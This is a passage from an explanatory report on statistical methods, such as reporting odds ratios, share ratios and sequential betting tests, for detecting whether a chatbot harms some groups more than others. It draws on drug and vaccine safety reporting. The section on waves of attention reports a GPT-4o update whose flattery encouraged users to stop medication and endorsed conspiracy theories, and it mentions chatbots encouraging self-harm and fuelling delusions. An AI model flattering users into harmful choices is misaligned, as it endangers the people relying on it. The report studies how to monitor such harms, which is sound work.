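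Van der Heijden and colleagues examined this problem for sex differences in drug reports. People are more likely to report new facial hair or loss of scalp hair in women, but if they do so whatever the drug, this bias cancels out of the ratio. Only a bias that depends on the sex, the drug and the reaction together can distort it, and the researchers found it difficult to imagine examples. For diclofenac and severe allergic reactions, the ROR was 12.4 in men and 10.0 in women. Their counts give a ratio of men's ROR to women's of 1.2, with an interval from about 0.5 to 3.0, so the reports contain no clear evidence of a sex difference.

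Examples are easier to imagine for chatbots. A news story about a particular chatbot encouraging a teenager to self-harm links an age group, a product and a harm. If the story triples teenagers' self-harm reports for that chatbot but does not change reports about other chatbots, the ratio of RORs is 3, and the extra comparison has removed none of the reporting bias.

The ratio of RORs also hides more real harm. If every chatbot encourages teenagers to self-harm twice as often as it does adults, each has an ROR of 2 and the ratio is 1. The ratio can show that one chatbot is worse for teenagers than its competitors, but it misses any harm to teenagers that all chatbots share equally.

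### Reports without an age

An analyst who compares teenagers with adults has to exclude reports that give no age, which affects the comparison as if those reports had never been filed. The algebra stays the same, except that each reporting probability is multiplied by the chance that the report gives an age.

*Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Exposure Odds Ratios in Complete Records Logistic Regression* (Bartlett, Harel and Carpenter, 2015) gives the general rule. Dropping incomplete records leaves an odds ratio unbiased in large samples if the probability that a record is complete is the product of two factors, one depending only on the group and the other only on the outcome. If completeness depends on group and outcome in any other way, the odds ratio is generally biased. The table applies this rule to the example with equal harm rates.

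| Reports that give an age | Teenagers: self-harm, bad advice | Adults: self-harm, bad advice | ROR |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20, 50 | 360, 900 | 1.0 |
| 50% of teenagers' reports, 80% of adults' | 10, 25 | 288, 720 | 1.0 |
| 90% of self-harm reports, 50% of bad-advice reports | 18, 25 | 324, 450 | 1.0 |
| Teenagers: 80% for self-harm, 40% for bad advice; adults: 60% for both | 16, 20 | 216, 540 | 2.0 |

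The pattern in the last row could easily arise. Parents who report encouragement of self-harm would probably state their child's age, while a teenager who complains about bad advice might leave the field blank after giving a false age to open the account. The interval runs from 1.02 to 3.9, which just meets the usual rule for a signal. Counting everyone of unknown age as an adult doesn't fix the problem, because the ROR is still 2.04.

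Missing ages can also hide a true signal. If self-harm were twice as common among teenagers but half of their self-harm reports omitted age, while all other reports included it, the counts would return to 20 and 50 and the ROR would return to 1.

About 40 per cent of the reports in the last row of the table have no age, a realistic share for drug reports. *A manufacturer-aware cross-system benchmark for pediatric pharmacovigilance signal concordance* (Shi, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that an exact age is unavailable in 42.0 per cent of 24.4 million FDA drug reports and 23.0 per cent of Canadian ones. In the FDA data, 51.9 per cent of the reports without an age describe a serious outcome, compared with 66.7 per cent of those with an age. Consumers sent 52.0 per cent of the reports without an age and 37.4 per cent of the others.

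Reports can omit the patient's sex in the same way. *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis and cross-database consistency assessment of resmetirom-related adverse events* (Zhong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,409 FDA reports about a new liver drug. Only 57 of them gave the patient's sex. Of those 57, 61.4 per cent described a serious outcome, compared with 28.4 per cent of the reports that left sex out.

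Both studies show that missing labels depend on the type of harm. This biases an ROR only if the dependence is stronger in one group than in another, which is hard to check when the group label itself is missing. Bartlett and colleagues recommend testing whether missingness is related to the recorded fields, but caution that such tests cannot be definitive.

Results can change a good deal when analysts drop incomplete reports. *Disproportionality analysis of adverse event reporting with aspirin, statins, and their co-exposure* kept reports with unknown details as a separate category in its main models, which flagged 31 reactions. An analysis restricted to complete reports retained 53.83 per cent of the data and flagged 21 of the 31. Some of the other ten may not have been flagged only because fewer reports remained.

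An analyst who assumes nothing about the missing ages can calculate the highest and lowest possible RORs. In the last row of the table, 148 self-harm reports and 390 bad-advice reports have no age. If all of these self-harm reports came from teenagers and all of these bad-advice reports from adults, the ROR would be 35. If the reverse were true, it would be 0.06.

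## What happens when publicity or lawsuits bring in reports?

In the invented example, publicity tripled teenagers' self-harm reports. Reports about some real products have jumped far more, but most official drug warnings seem to have had little effect on reporting.

Publicity, warnings or lawsuits can raise the number of reports without any rise in harm, which researchers call stimulated reporting. A related problem is notoriety bias, in which people who have come to associate a harm with a product recognise the harm more readily and report it more often. According to Fusaroli and colleagues, people are also more likely to record the harm under the specific term that has become widely known.

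### Autism and the MMR vaccine

Up to 1998, VigiBase held a single report of autism after the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. In 1999 there were 42, when 0.4 were expected. The vaccine had not changed, but a fraudulent paper, since retracted, had claimed that it caused autism, drawing enormous attention.

The IC for 1999 is 5.6 even with shrinkage, which kept the single report from counting as a signal. Shrinkage protects against signals that arise by chance, but chance did not produce 42 reports when only 0.4 were expected.

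Autism also became disproportionately common in reports about other vaccines, none of which causes it. Attention that spreads to other products in this way distorts comparisons between products less than attention that stays on one. If a news story triples teenagers' self-harm reports for one chatbot and doubles them for its competitors, the ratio of RORs rises to 1.5 instead of 3.

### What FDA warnings did to reporting

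MMR is famous because the jump was so large, so it is a poor guide to what publicity usually does. In *Stimulated Reporting*, Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014) looked for a general pattern in FAERS, using 100 drugs that had been the subject of an FDA alert. They compared report counts in the two quarters before each alert with those in the two quarters after. For 43 of the drugs, they also measured the change around a sham alert dated five quarters before the real one.

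Reports rose by at least 50 per cent after 7 of the 43 real alerts and 7 of the 43 sham alerts. The median change was a rise of 1 per cent after real alerts and 9 per cent after sham alerts, but the difference was not significant.

The team then counted only reports of the harm named in the alert, for 61 drug-harm pairs. Over four quarters, the median fell by 4.8 per cent after real alerts and rose by 59.3 per cent after sham ones. Timing is a more likely explanation for this difference than warnings suppressing reports. The sham alerts may be a poor control, because the year after each one was the year just before the real alert, when reports of the harm may already have been building up and helping to prompt the warning.

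The study also left out the harms for which publicity could increase reporting the most. A pair needed at least five reports in the quarter before the alert, so a harm that almost nobody had reported, like autism after MMR before 1999, could not qualify. Hoffman and colleagues did find exceptions, most of which involved the heart or blood vessels, but they also list sharply higher reporting of suicidality and hostility. Four of the five authors worked for AdverseEvents, Inc., which analysed FAERS data commercially.

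Moore, Morrow and colleagues (2020), in *US Food and Drug Administration Safety Advisories and Reporting*, studied 16 FDA warnings issued between 2010 and 2015. They used the ROR in an unusual way, to compare a drug's reports in the year after a warning with its reports in the two years before. Data problems kept them from evaluating two warnings. Of the other 14, four were followed by a large and statistically significant increase, three by a smaller one, and seven by no significant change. The table shows the four large increases and two of the seven cases without a significant change.

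| Drug and harm | Two years before: reports of the harm / all reports | Year after: reports of the harm / all reports | ROR, after against before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pioglitazone, bladder cancer | 63 / 700 | 1,351 / 1,687 | 40.6 |
| Canagliflozin, fractures | 4 / 5,964 | 44 / 3,323 | 20.0 |
| Topiramate, cleft palate | 16 / 1,891 | 38 / 899 | 5.2 |
| Olmesartan, poor absorption of food | 63 / 526 | 69 / 200 | 3.9 |
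| Zolpidem, next-day impairment | 108 / 1,317 | 138 / 1,667 | 1.0 |
| Methylphenidate, priapism | 10 / 5,392 | 2 / 2,267 | 0.5 |

The two studies are compatible. A typical warning does little, and a few warnings precede enormous increases.

Earlier studies found stimulated reporting more often. An Australian study, for example, found higher RORs after media coverage of a sleeping pill. But Hoffman and colleagues point out that these studies generally covered a single drug or group of drugs, which researchers may have picked because their reports had visibly changed. The average drug warning is probably the wrong comparison for chatbots, because a lawsuit over a teenager's death gets far more coverage than a notice to doctors about heart rhythm.

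These studies measured each drug's reports as a whole, but the effect on a subgroup ratio depends on whether one group responds more than another. Some evidence suggests that this happens. In the United States, news of a settlement prompted many servicemembers to complain to the federal consumer-finance regulator, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2025). In Germany, reports about two ADHD drugs in children and adolescents peaked in 2013, and *Prescribing trends and spontaneous reporting patterns of adverse drug reactions* suggests that published warnings may have prompted them. Neither example includes an estimate of how much reporting changed in one group relative to another.

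### Do reports peak early?

In 1984 J. C. P. Weber described how British reports about anti-inflammatory painkillers rose for about two years after a drug's approval and then declined. Later writers turned this "Weber effect" into a general rule, although British guidelines at the time told doctors to watch new drugs especially closely for exactly two years.

Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues (2014), in *The Weber Effect*, tested the rule on 334,984 FAERS reports about 62 drugs approved between 2006 and 2010. On average, reports increased for about three quarters and then stayed roughly level for the next 13. Of the 42 drugs the team could test for a decline after the second year, 20 had a significant trend, and only six of those were downward.

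The researchers had no data on how many people took each drug, so the number of reports could have stayed level while the rate per patient fell, if sales were growing. They cite another study that adjusted for use and also found no Weber effect. More recently, *Diverging Safety Signals* found the effect in European reports for one of three treatments for spinal muscular atrophy.

Weber also observed that reports of mild reactions accounted for the decline, while reports of serious ones stayed fairly constant. This matters more for ratios than the peak does, because a drug's serious harms would make up a growing share of its reports even if nothing about the drug changed.

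If this happened with a chatbot, it would distort comparisons between age groups that started using it at different times. Suppose a company opens its chatbot to teenagers two years after adults. By then, adults report bad advice half as often as they used to, but still report self-harm as often as before. If both groups are harmed at the same rates, teenagers might file 20 reports about self-harm and 50 about bad advice, while adults file 360 and 450. The ROR for teenagers would be 0.5, and it would be 1 if self-harm were twice as common among them. That complaints about chatbots fade in this way is a guess. Frequent new versions might keep people interested in complaining.

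### Reports from lawyers

Lawyers can file reports themselves. *Alleged isotretinoin-associated inflammatory bowel disease* (2013) examined FAERS reports of bowel disease in people who had taken isotretinoin, an acne drug. Lawyers had filed 1,944 of the 2,214 reports (87.8 per cent), compared with 3.6 per cent of reports about all drugs. The study estimated that this inflated the signal by a factor of 5.82. A later study, *Isotretinoin Does Not Increase the Risk of Inflammatory Bowel Disease* (Gupta, Ray and colleagues, 2025), followed patients through their medical records and found no increase in risk.

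Acne patients are mostly young, so a campaign like this would also increase young people's share of all bowel disease reports. An analyst comparing age groups across the whole database could mistake the extra reports from lawyers' clients for evidence that young people are more vulnerable.

Removing lawyers' reports is easy if the form identifies them, but lawsuits can also increase reporting indirectly. Pioglitazone, the diabetes drug at the top of the table, led to more than 10,000 lawsuits over bladder cancer, yet only two reports from the year after the warning had a code linking them to litigation. Moore and colleagues think lawyers' television and internet advertising for clients probably makes patients and doctors more aware of a suspected harm.

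The evidence on advertising is mixed. Schachtman Law's *Lawsuit Industry Advertising Indirectly Stimulates Adverse Event Reporting* discusses a study of 412,901 reports about drugs named in lawyers' advertisements for clients. Reporting was associated with FDA safety actions and Google searches, but not with the advertising. Advertising could still have an indirect effect. If an advertisement leads people to search for a drug and then file a report, a model that includes searches may show no separate association between advertising and reporting.

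### How a flood of reports hides other signals

A large number of reports about one product can also hide a true signal for another, an effect analysts call masking. For example, the antidepressant venlafaxine has been on the American market since 1993, but an excess of rhabdomyolysis (muscle breakdown) reports for it did not appear in VigiBase until 2010, when there were 81 reports compared with 23 expected.

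Statins, which lower cholesterol, are an established cause of rhabdomyolysis and still account for 43 per cent of its reports. Reports with statins made rhabdomyolysis look common across the database, so the expected number for venlafaxine was too high. This masking delayed the venlafaxine signal by seven years. In 2003 there were 15 reports with venlafaxine against 23 expected. When Fusaroli and colleagues removed the rhabdomyolysis reports that involved statins, 14 remained against 6 expected.

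Statins do cause the reaction, so publicity does not explain all of the statin reports. But one statin, cerivastatin, had attracted a great deal of attention before it was withdrawn from the market, and Fusaroli and colleagues suggest that the masking may have weakened partly because that attention faded.

The FDA officials Monica Muñoz and Gerald Dal Pan measured how much masking comes from lawsuits by screening FAERS twice, with and without reports linked to litigation (Brennan, 2019, *FDA Officials Explain When Litigation Can Impact Drug Safety Signals*). The two screens together produced 209,198 signals, of which 90 per cent appeared in both. About 4 per cent, or some 8,000, appeared only after the officials removed the litigation reports, and many of these concerned kidney disease. In one extreme case, metoclopramide, a drug for the stomach and gut, 65 per cent of 27,918 reports were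 linked to litigation. Muñoz and Dal Pan were responding to a study that had found no meaningful distortion of known signals for two other drugs involved in lawsuits.

Masking can affect one group and spare another. Suppose teenagers file 100 reports about a small chatbot, 10 of them about self-harm, and 1,000 reports about all other chatbots, 50 of them about self-harm. The within-group ROR for the small chatbot is 2.1. Then a lawsuit against a larger competitor brings in 100 more reports of teenage self-harm, all about the competitor, and the ROR for the small chatbot falls to 0.7. The lawsuit would have hidden the signal among teenagers, but a signal among adults for the same chatbot would remain if adults' reports had not changed.

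### Three waves of attention to chatbots

In the third week of April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Users complained that it had encouraged people to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories, and OpenAI had withdrawn it by 29 April. Some of the complaints came from people who had tried to provoke absurd answers. Dai and colleagues compare this to informal red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its faults. Drug reports have no close equivalent, because few patients take a medicine to provoke a side effect.

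The update reached users of all ages, so the wave of complaints may not have distorted a comparison between age groups. In the invented example where self-harm is truly twice as common among teenagers, the ROR is 2. If complaints about flattery doubled the comparison reports from both age groups, the ROR would still be 2. If they doubled only the adults' comparison reports, it would rise to 4, and if they doubled only the teenagers', it would fall to 1. The effect therefore depends on the ages of the people who use the platform where the complaints spread.

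A second wave followed in the summer of 2025, when newspapers published long accounts of people whose delusions had grown as they talked with a chatbot. Several of them, including Allan Brooks, were adults. If such stories tripled adults' reports of delusions and left teenagers' reports unchanged, the ROR for teenagers would fall to a third of its true value.

The coverage also gave people a term, "AI psychosis", which the psychologists' magazine *Monitor on Psychology* used in the title of a September 2026 article, *Understanding "AI psychosis"* (American Psychological Association, 2026). A parent who would once have reported that a son was behaving strangely may now report AI psychosis, and whoever codes the report will put it in a different category. The number of reports about delusions could then rise even if the total number of reports did not.

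Lawsuits over teenagers and Character.AI are the most likely to produce a false subgroup signal. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and other families later sued. Coverage ties one age group to one product and one harm, so even the ratio of RORs would not cancel its effect on reporting. In November 2025 the company barred under-18s from open-ended chats. A later fall in teenagers' reports could mean that fewer of them were using the product, that fewer were being harmed, or that those who had lied about their age were not reporting harm.

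The collections described earlier cannot show whether any of this happened. The r/ChatGPT posts cover the GPT-4o update but don't include the posters' ages. The Human Line Project began collecting accounts only after coverage of delusions had started, so it has no accounts from before then. Comparing monthly counts of FTC complaints by age and product before and after October 2024 would test this more directly, at least for people who chose to give their age.

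### Real cases that publicity brings in

Stimulated reports can be true, as in the invented example, where publicity led teenagers to report more of the cases that had occurred. Such reports are good evidence that a harm exists but weaker evidence that teenagers suffer it more than adults. Moore and colleagues make a similar point about mass lawsuits, arguing that lawyers who advertise for clients and find thousands with credible evidence may have uncovered a serious and widespread harm.

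An analyst can start with the reports that arrived before the publicity. Pioglitazone had 63 reports of bladder cancer in the two years before the FDA's warning, 9 per cent of all its reports, while MMR had one report of autism before the publicity about it. If a subgroup signal was present before the first lawsuit, the lawsuit did not create it, although earlier, less visible publicity might have.

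The date of the harm also helps distinguish a real increase from the effect of publicity. If publicity only persuades people to come forward, many new reports should describe events from months or years earlier, whereas a real increase should produce mostly reports of recent events. This check requires reports that say when the harm happened, and more than half of the Human Line Project's accounts do not give the month. It is also weaker for a new product, because even the earliest harms would be recent.

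If reports of a harm rise at the same time for products that have no plausible reason to cause it, this suggests that publicity is driving the rise, as it did when autism reports spread to other vaccines. This is harder to judge for chatbots, because competitors may share the same fault. The content of the reports may help, because a saved conversation that shows the same behaviour in different words is better evidence of a real problem than a report that repeats the details of a newspaper story.

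None of this solves the problem when harm and publicity rise together, as they probably will if a chatbot starts to hurt more teenagers.

### Complaints written with AI

People can now use AI to write complaints. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which takes complaints about banks, lenders and credit-reporting agencies, received 1,657,600 complaints in 2023, 3,187,900 in 2024 and 6,635,400 in 2025. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (March 2026) linked the increase to language models and AI agents, which it said "empower bad actors" to flood the system with duplicate and spurious complaints. American Default's *CFPB Consumer Complaint Volume*, an unofficial tracker, counts 662,917 complaints in May 2026, 60 per cent more than a year earlier.

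The bureau does not estimate how many complaints AI wrote, and the increase seems to have other causes as well. By the bureau's own figures, complaints nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. American Banker's *CFPB complaints skyrocket amid efforts to defund, cut staff* names a scam that spread on TikTok as one likely factor in 2025. Copying, which needs no AI, also accounts for some of the volume. Frank on Fraud's *How Copy-Paste Credit Washers Wrecked The CFPB Database* traces one florid account of identity theft that 5,097 other people in 32 states submitted word for word.

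It is still plausible that AI contributes to such surges. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) collected 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions where officials or other credible sources blamed AI for a surge in demand on a public service. In nearly all of them, people used language models to generate text and did the rest of the process themselves. The researchers saw no clear sign yet of agents working through government websites on their own, and they make no causal claim. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) cites research by Sang and Bae that found consumers increasingly using ChatGPT to draft complaints.

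It is hard to tell which groups the surge over-represents, because only 10 per cent of the CFPB's complaints in 2025 gave the consumer's age. Location is better recorded. Georgia had the most complaints per resident of any state, and Vermont the fewest.

| Complaints in 2025 | Georgia | Vermont |
|---|---|---|
| Credit reporting | 462,641 | 963 |
| Mortgages | 1,672 | 38 |
| Everything else | 53,418 | 392 |
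| Total | 517,731 | 1,393 |

The between-group ROR for credit reporting in Georgia compared with Vermont is about 3.7, with an interval from 3.3 to 4.2. That interval is valid only if the complaints are independent. Complaints from thousands of people who copy the same text are not, so the true uncertainty is much wider. Georgians may also have more genuine trouble with their credit reports, and the counts do not show who used AI.

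Georgia's many credit-reporting complaints also make every other problem there look rare. Georgia sent about 2.6 times as many mortgage complaints per resident as Vermont, but its ROR for mortgages is 0.12, which suggests that Georgians have much less trouble with them. Removing the credit-reporting complaints raises the ROR only to 0.32, because Georgians also complain much more about other things, especially debt collection.

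*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) groups 687,241 complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau by the education level and urbanisation of the writer's ZIP code. Researchers could build on this work to find out who uses AI to write complaints, but a ZIP code describes a neighbourhood, and the writer may be very different from their neighbours.

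AI writing tools could reduce one bias in reports of harm from AI by helping people who have limited English or are daunted by a government form. Schmitz and colleagues cite an app for requesting city services in Boston that increased reports by 33 per cent just by making them easier to send. But the tools could also add a bias, because someone badly hurt by a chatbot may not want to ask one for help, while someone with a billing dispute probably won't mind. If that reluctance were stronger in one age group than another, it would bias the ROR. This is speculation, but researchers could test it by asking on the form whether the person used AI to write the report.

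The CFPB has begun to change who can complain and how. It now directs people to dispute an error with the credit-reporting agency before complaining to the bureau. On 24 June 2026 it announced a wider overhaul, which Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Announces Major Overhaul of Consumer Complaint System* (2026) calls one of the most significant since the system opened in 2011. If credit-reporting complaints fall, Georgia's ROR for mortgages will probably rise, even if people there have no more trouble with mortgages than before.

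## Does comparing reports with the user population work better?

Dividing the number of mortgage complaints by the number of residents showed an excess in Georgia that the ROR had hidden. Similarly, an analyst who knew what fraction of a chatbot's users were teenagers could compare it with the teenage share of self-harm reports, leaving billing complaints out of the calculation.

Jessica Dai, Paula Gradu, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Benjamin Recht built a statistical test on this idea in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*. The test covers one system and one harm. It raises an alarm when there is good evidence that a group's share of reports is more than β times its share of users, where the analyst chooses β. If teenagers are 10 per cent of users and β is 1.5, the alarm requires good evidence that they send more than 15 per cent of the reports.

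### From a share of reports to a relative risk

A group's share ratio is its share of reports divided by its share of the population. To connect this ratio with harm, the Berkeley team defines the report-to-incidence ratio, written ρ, as the probability that a user files a report divided by the probability that a user suffers the harm. The same ratio within one group is ρ_G. Relative risk (RR) is the group's harm rate divided by the average rate for all users, including that group.

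The link takes three lines. By Bayes' rule,

share ratio = Pr(report | group) / Pr(report)

The definition of ρ turns each probability of reporting into a harm rate multiplied by a report-to-incidence ratio, so

share ratio = RR × (ρ_G / ρ)

If ρ_G is at most b times ρ, and the share ratio is at least β, then

RR ≥ β / b

Suppose no group's report-to-incidence ratio is more than 25 per cent above the average, so b is 1.25. A group with a share ratio of at least 1.75 then has a relative risk of at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4.

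An analyst cannot calculate b from the reports, because they do not show how many people were harmed. The analyst has to assume a value or estimate it from other evidence, then multiply it by the lowest relative risk worth acting on to get β. Mistaken reports also count towards ρ, so b can be large for a group whose members often report harm that did not happen.

A second result in the paper gives a minimum for the harm rate itself:

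harm rate ≥ (β − f) / (t − f)

Here t is how often harmed members of the group report, and f is how often unharmed members do, both as multiples of the average reporting rate across all users. If β is 1.5, t is 2 and f is 1, at least half the group has been harmed. But a t of 2 is implausibly low for a rare harm. In the invented chatbot example where self-harm is twice as common among teenagers, 4 in a million users report self-harm, compared with 2 per cent of the teenagers who experience it. That makes t 5,000, and with the same β and f, the minimum share of the group that has been harmed falls from one half to 1 in 10,000.

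### Checking after every report

Reports arrive one at a time, and an administrator will want to check them often. An ordinary significance test is designed to be run once, and repeating it after every report will eventually produce a false alarm, even if nothing is wrong. A sequential test, like the one used to monitor the r/ChatGPT posts, keeps the risk of a false alarm below a set limit.

The simpler of the team's two methods, a sequential Z-test, compares the number of reports from a group with β times the expected number plus a safety margin. If a chatbot has 420 reports and 10 per cent of its users are teenagers, the expected number from teenagers is 42. With β at 1, two age groups and an overall false-alarm limit of 10 per cent, a test run only once could raise an alarm at 53 reports from teenagers. The sequential test needs about 83, or 67 in a version whose guarantee is only approximate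 and holds best when there are many reports.

The other method treats the test as a bet against the claim that the group is not over-represented. The stake, W, starts at 1 and changes with each report:

new W = old W × [1 + λ(x − βm)]

The population share is m, and x is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if it does not. The size of the bet, λ, lies between 0 and 1, and the method adjusts it using earlier reports. With m at 0.1, β at 1 and λ fixed at 1, a teenager's report multiplies W by 1.9 and anyone else's multiplies it by 0.9. If teenagers send exactly 10 per cent of reports, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1, so the bet is fair. A fair bet has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever growing twentyfold (Ville's inequality), so an alarm set at W = 20 has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever going off by accident. If teenagers send 20 per cent of reports, W typically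 reaches 20 after about 70 reports.

To test many groups, the administrator runs one bet for each and divides the permitted false-alarm probability equally among them (a Bonferroni correction). If the total is limited to 10 per cent, a group's W must reach 290 to raise an alarm when there are 29 groups, and 1,150 when there are 115. Because W compounds, testing four times as many groups requires only about a quarter more reports.

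It takes many more reports to detect a difference in a small group. If speakers of a minority language are 1 per cent of users and send 2 per cent of reports, the same fixed bet needs about 770 reports to reach 20. That is eleven times as many as for teenagers whose share has also doubled.

These guarantees protect only against errors due to chance. They also assume that reports are drawn independently from the same source, which would not be true of a batch of reports prompted by a lawsuit.

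### Young men and myocarditis

The team first replayed VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid vaccination. The messenger-RNA vaccines cause it in rare cases, mostly in young men. The team defined 29 groups by age, sex or both, and set the limit on false alarms at 10 per cent. Setting β to 2, the lowest value used, meant assuming that no group files mistaken reports at more than twice the average reporting rate.

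| Method | Men aged 18–29, β = 2 | Men aged 18–29, β = 3 | Males aged 12–17, β = 2 | Males aged 12–17, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-test, approximate | 34 reports (22 Feb) | 70 (30 Mar) | 256 (10 May) | 324 (18 May) |
| Z-test, exact guarantee | 69 (28 Mar) | 111 (20 Apr) | 530 (30 May) | 612 (6 June) |
| Betting | 61 (23 Mar) | 80 (5 Apr) | 241 (8 May) | 302 (15 May) |

All the dates are in 2021. Every version flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, after 34 to 111 reports. Boys were flagged later, partly because 12- to 15-year-olds could not get the vaccine until May.

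American vaccine advisers met to discuss the problem on 23 June, two to four months after the test would have flagged the men. By 11 June, VAERS had received 1,226 reports of myocarditis or inflammation of the membrane around the heart (Gargano, Wallace and colleagues, 2021, *Use of mRNA COVID-19 Vaccine After Reports of Myocarditis Among Vaccine Recipients*). The gap somewhat overstates the time the test would have saved. Before the meeting, doctors had already reviewed hundreds of patients' records, and the advisers had to weigh the risk against the benefits of vaccination before deciding to keep recommending the vaccine for everyone aged 12 and over. An earlier alarm would have helped to start that work, but much of it would still have been necessary.

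The test also had advantages that a monitor of chatbots would lack. The researchers knew which harm to look for and selected reports that mentioned it. A search across hundreds of harms would have needed a higher threshold for each one. Clinicians were also legally required to report serious events after Covid vaccination. *Myocarditis Cases Reported After mRNA-Based COVID-19 Vaccination in the US* (Oster, Shay and colleagues, 2022) found that most of the myocarditis reports, 1,626 of 1,991, met the official case definition.

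The researchers also had population shares, but their government dataset gave vaccinations by age and by sex separately. They multiplied the two shares to estimate, for example, the share of vaccinated people who were boys aged 12 to 17. This is correct only if the ratio of males to females among vaccinated people is the same at every age. Better figures existed, since Oster and colleagues had counts of doses by age and sex together.

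A harder problem is that young men get more myocarditis even without a vaccine. From insurance claims before the pandemic, Oster and colleagues expected 1.76 cases per million doses in the week after vaccination among men aged 18 to 24, and 0.38 among women of that age. None of their estimates for groups other than males aged 16 to 29 exceeded 1.0. Coincidental cases alone could therefore have given men aged 18 to 24 a share ratio of around 2, the lowest β in the experiment. The vaccine's effect was far larger, since the reported rate for these men after a second Pfizer dose was 52.4 per million, about thirty times the expected number. The margin may be much narrower for chatbots. If teenagers harm themselves more often than adults for reasons unrelated to AI, and people blame a chatbot for some of those cases, teenagers will be over-represented in the reports even if the chatbot has no effect.

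Medical records later confirmed the general pattern. Goddard, Hanson and colleagues (2022), in *Incidence of Myocarditis/Pericarditis Following mRNA COVID-19 Vaccination Among Children and Younger Adults*, searched the records of eight American health systems and found higher rates than VAERS had, with similar differences by age and sex. Their figures also suggest that reporting may be uneven between the sexes. After a second Pfizer dose, the rate among 12- to 15-year-olds was about 6 times higher in boys than in girls in the medical records, and 11 times higher in VAERS. Doctors may have been more likely to recognise or report the condition in boys. But the medical records contained only five cases among these girls, and the cases counted included inflammation of the membrane around the heart, so the gap may not be real.

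### Simulated complaints about mortgages

The second test is closer to AI, since lenders often use software to decide on loans. It draws on an investigation by the news outlet The Markup, which found that American lenders in 2019 were more likely to reject people of colour than white applicants with similar finances. Latino applicants were 40 per cent more likely to be rejected, according to Marketplace (2021). The reporters could not account for credit scores because the public data omit them.

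Nobody had collected complaints from these applicants, so the Berkeley team simulated them. The researchers formed 115 groups by race, sex and age from data on 183,000 applicants to three large lenders. They counted a person as harmed if a lender refused a loan despite a healthy ratio of debt to income. They tried three patterns of reporting among refused applicants. In the first, those with healthier finances were more likely to report. In the second, everyone reported. In the third, those with worse finances were more likely to report, so most complaints did not involve the harm under study. The team considers this pattern unlikely.

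The data show who was refused and why the simulation made them report, so the researchers could calculate the true b and the true relative risk. The table gives the betting method's results, averaged over 100 random orderings of the reports.

| Who reports | Largest b | β | Guaranteed relative risk (β/b) | True relative risk of first group flagged | Reports before first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
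| Mostly people with healthy finances | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.86 | 1.70 | 638 |
| | | 1.8 | 1.29 | 1.98 | 16,425 |
| Everyone refused | 2.3 | 1.2 | 0.52 | 1.65 | 519 |
| | | 1.8 | 0.78 | 1.89 | 9,977 |
| Mostly people with poor finances | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.44 | 1.65 | 403 |
| | | 1.8 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 4,629 |

If the guarantee is below 1, a flagged group could still be harmed less often than average. With b at 2.7, even the highest β guarantees only 0.67. β would have to exceed 2.7 to guarantee that a flagged group was at above-average risk.

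The groups that the test flagged were nearly always at higher risk than average. Across methods and settings, 35 combinations produced an alarm, and in 34 of them the first group flagged had an average relative risk of at least 1.47. The guarantee is much weaker because it assumes that the flagged group over-reports the most, which was usually not the case. This result is encouraging, but it depends on how harm and reporting were related in this dataset and may not hold in others.

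The exception was the approximate Z-test with β at 1.6, when people with poor finances reported most. It raised an alarm after 271 reports on average, and the groups it flagged first had an average relative risk of 1.05. The same test did better with β at 1.4 and at 1.8, so raising β did not reliably lead it to flag groups at higher risk.

Waiting times ranged from 60 to nearly 30,000 reports, and one combination raised no alarm within 40,000. The team suggests starting with a low β and raising it as reports accumulate, which the mathematics allows. Even at the lowest β, the betting method needed at least 400 reports on average, more than twice the 185 usable accounts in the Human Line Project's collection.

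Even the "true" relative risk is questionable, because it divides harmed people by all applicants in the group, including those with unhealthy debts. If 80 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another have healthy finances, and lenders refuse 10 per cent of the healthy applicants in both, the harm rates are 8 and 4 per cent. The first group would look twice as badly treated even though lenders had applied the same standard to everyone.

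### The teenagers again

In the chatbot example, teenagers are 10 per cent of users and normally report every harm half as often as adults. The share ratio uses only the self-harm reports. If 20 of 380 come from teenagers, their share of reports is 5.3 per cent, and dividing that by their 10 per cent share of users gives a share ratio of 0.53. The table compares the share ratio with the ROR in the same four cases. The two measures have different true values because the share ratio compares teenagers with all users, while the ROR compares them with adults.

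| What is different for teenagers | Share ratio | Its true value | ROR | Its true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing except half the reporting | 0.53 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Self-harm is truly twice as common | 1.0 | 1.82 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Publicity triples their self-harm reporting | 1.43 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Every harm is truly twice as common | 1.0 | 1.82 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The share ratio is wrong in all four cases, and the ROR is wrong in two. Teenagers' general reluctance to report cancels out of the ROR but lowers the share ratio, which makes their risk look unusually low when it is average and average when it is high.

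Publicity distorts the share ratio less, but only because teenagers' usual reluctance to report happens to offset part of the effect. If teenagers normally reported as readily as adults and publicity then tripled their self-harm reports, the share ratio would be 2.5.

The last row shows the share ratio's advantage. If teenagers reported as readily as adults, the share ratio would rise to the correct 1.82, whereas the ROR would stay at 1. The share ratio is also unaffected by the adults' billing disputes that raised the ROR to 2.5 in an earlier example, and by the teenagers' complaints about an age check that lowered the ROR to 1.

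Someone who had measured teenagers' reluctance to report could correct for it. In the second row, their report-to-incidence ratio is 0.55 times the average, so the correction is to divide 1.0 by 0.55, which gives 1.82. The ROR makes a similar correction without that measurement, as long as the two age groups get bad advice equally often.

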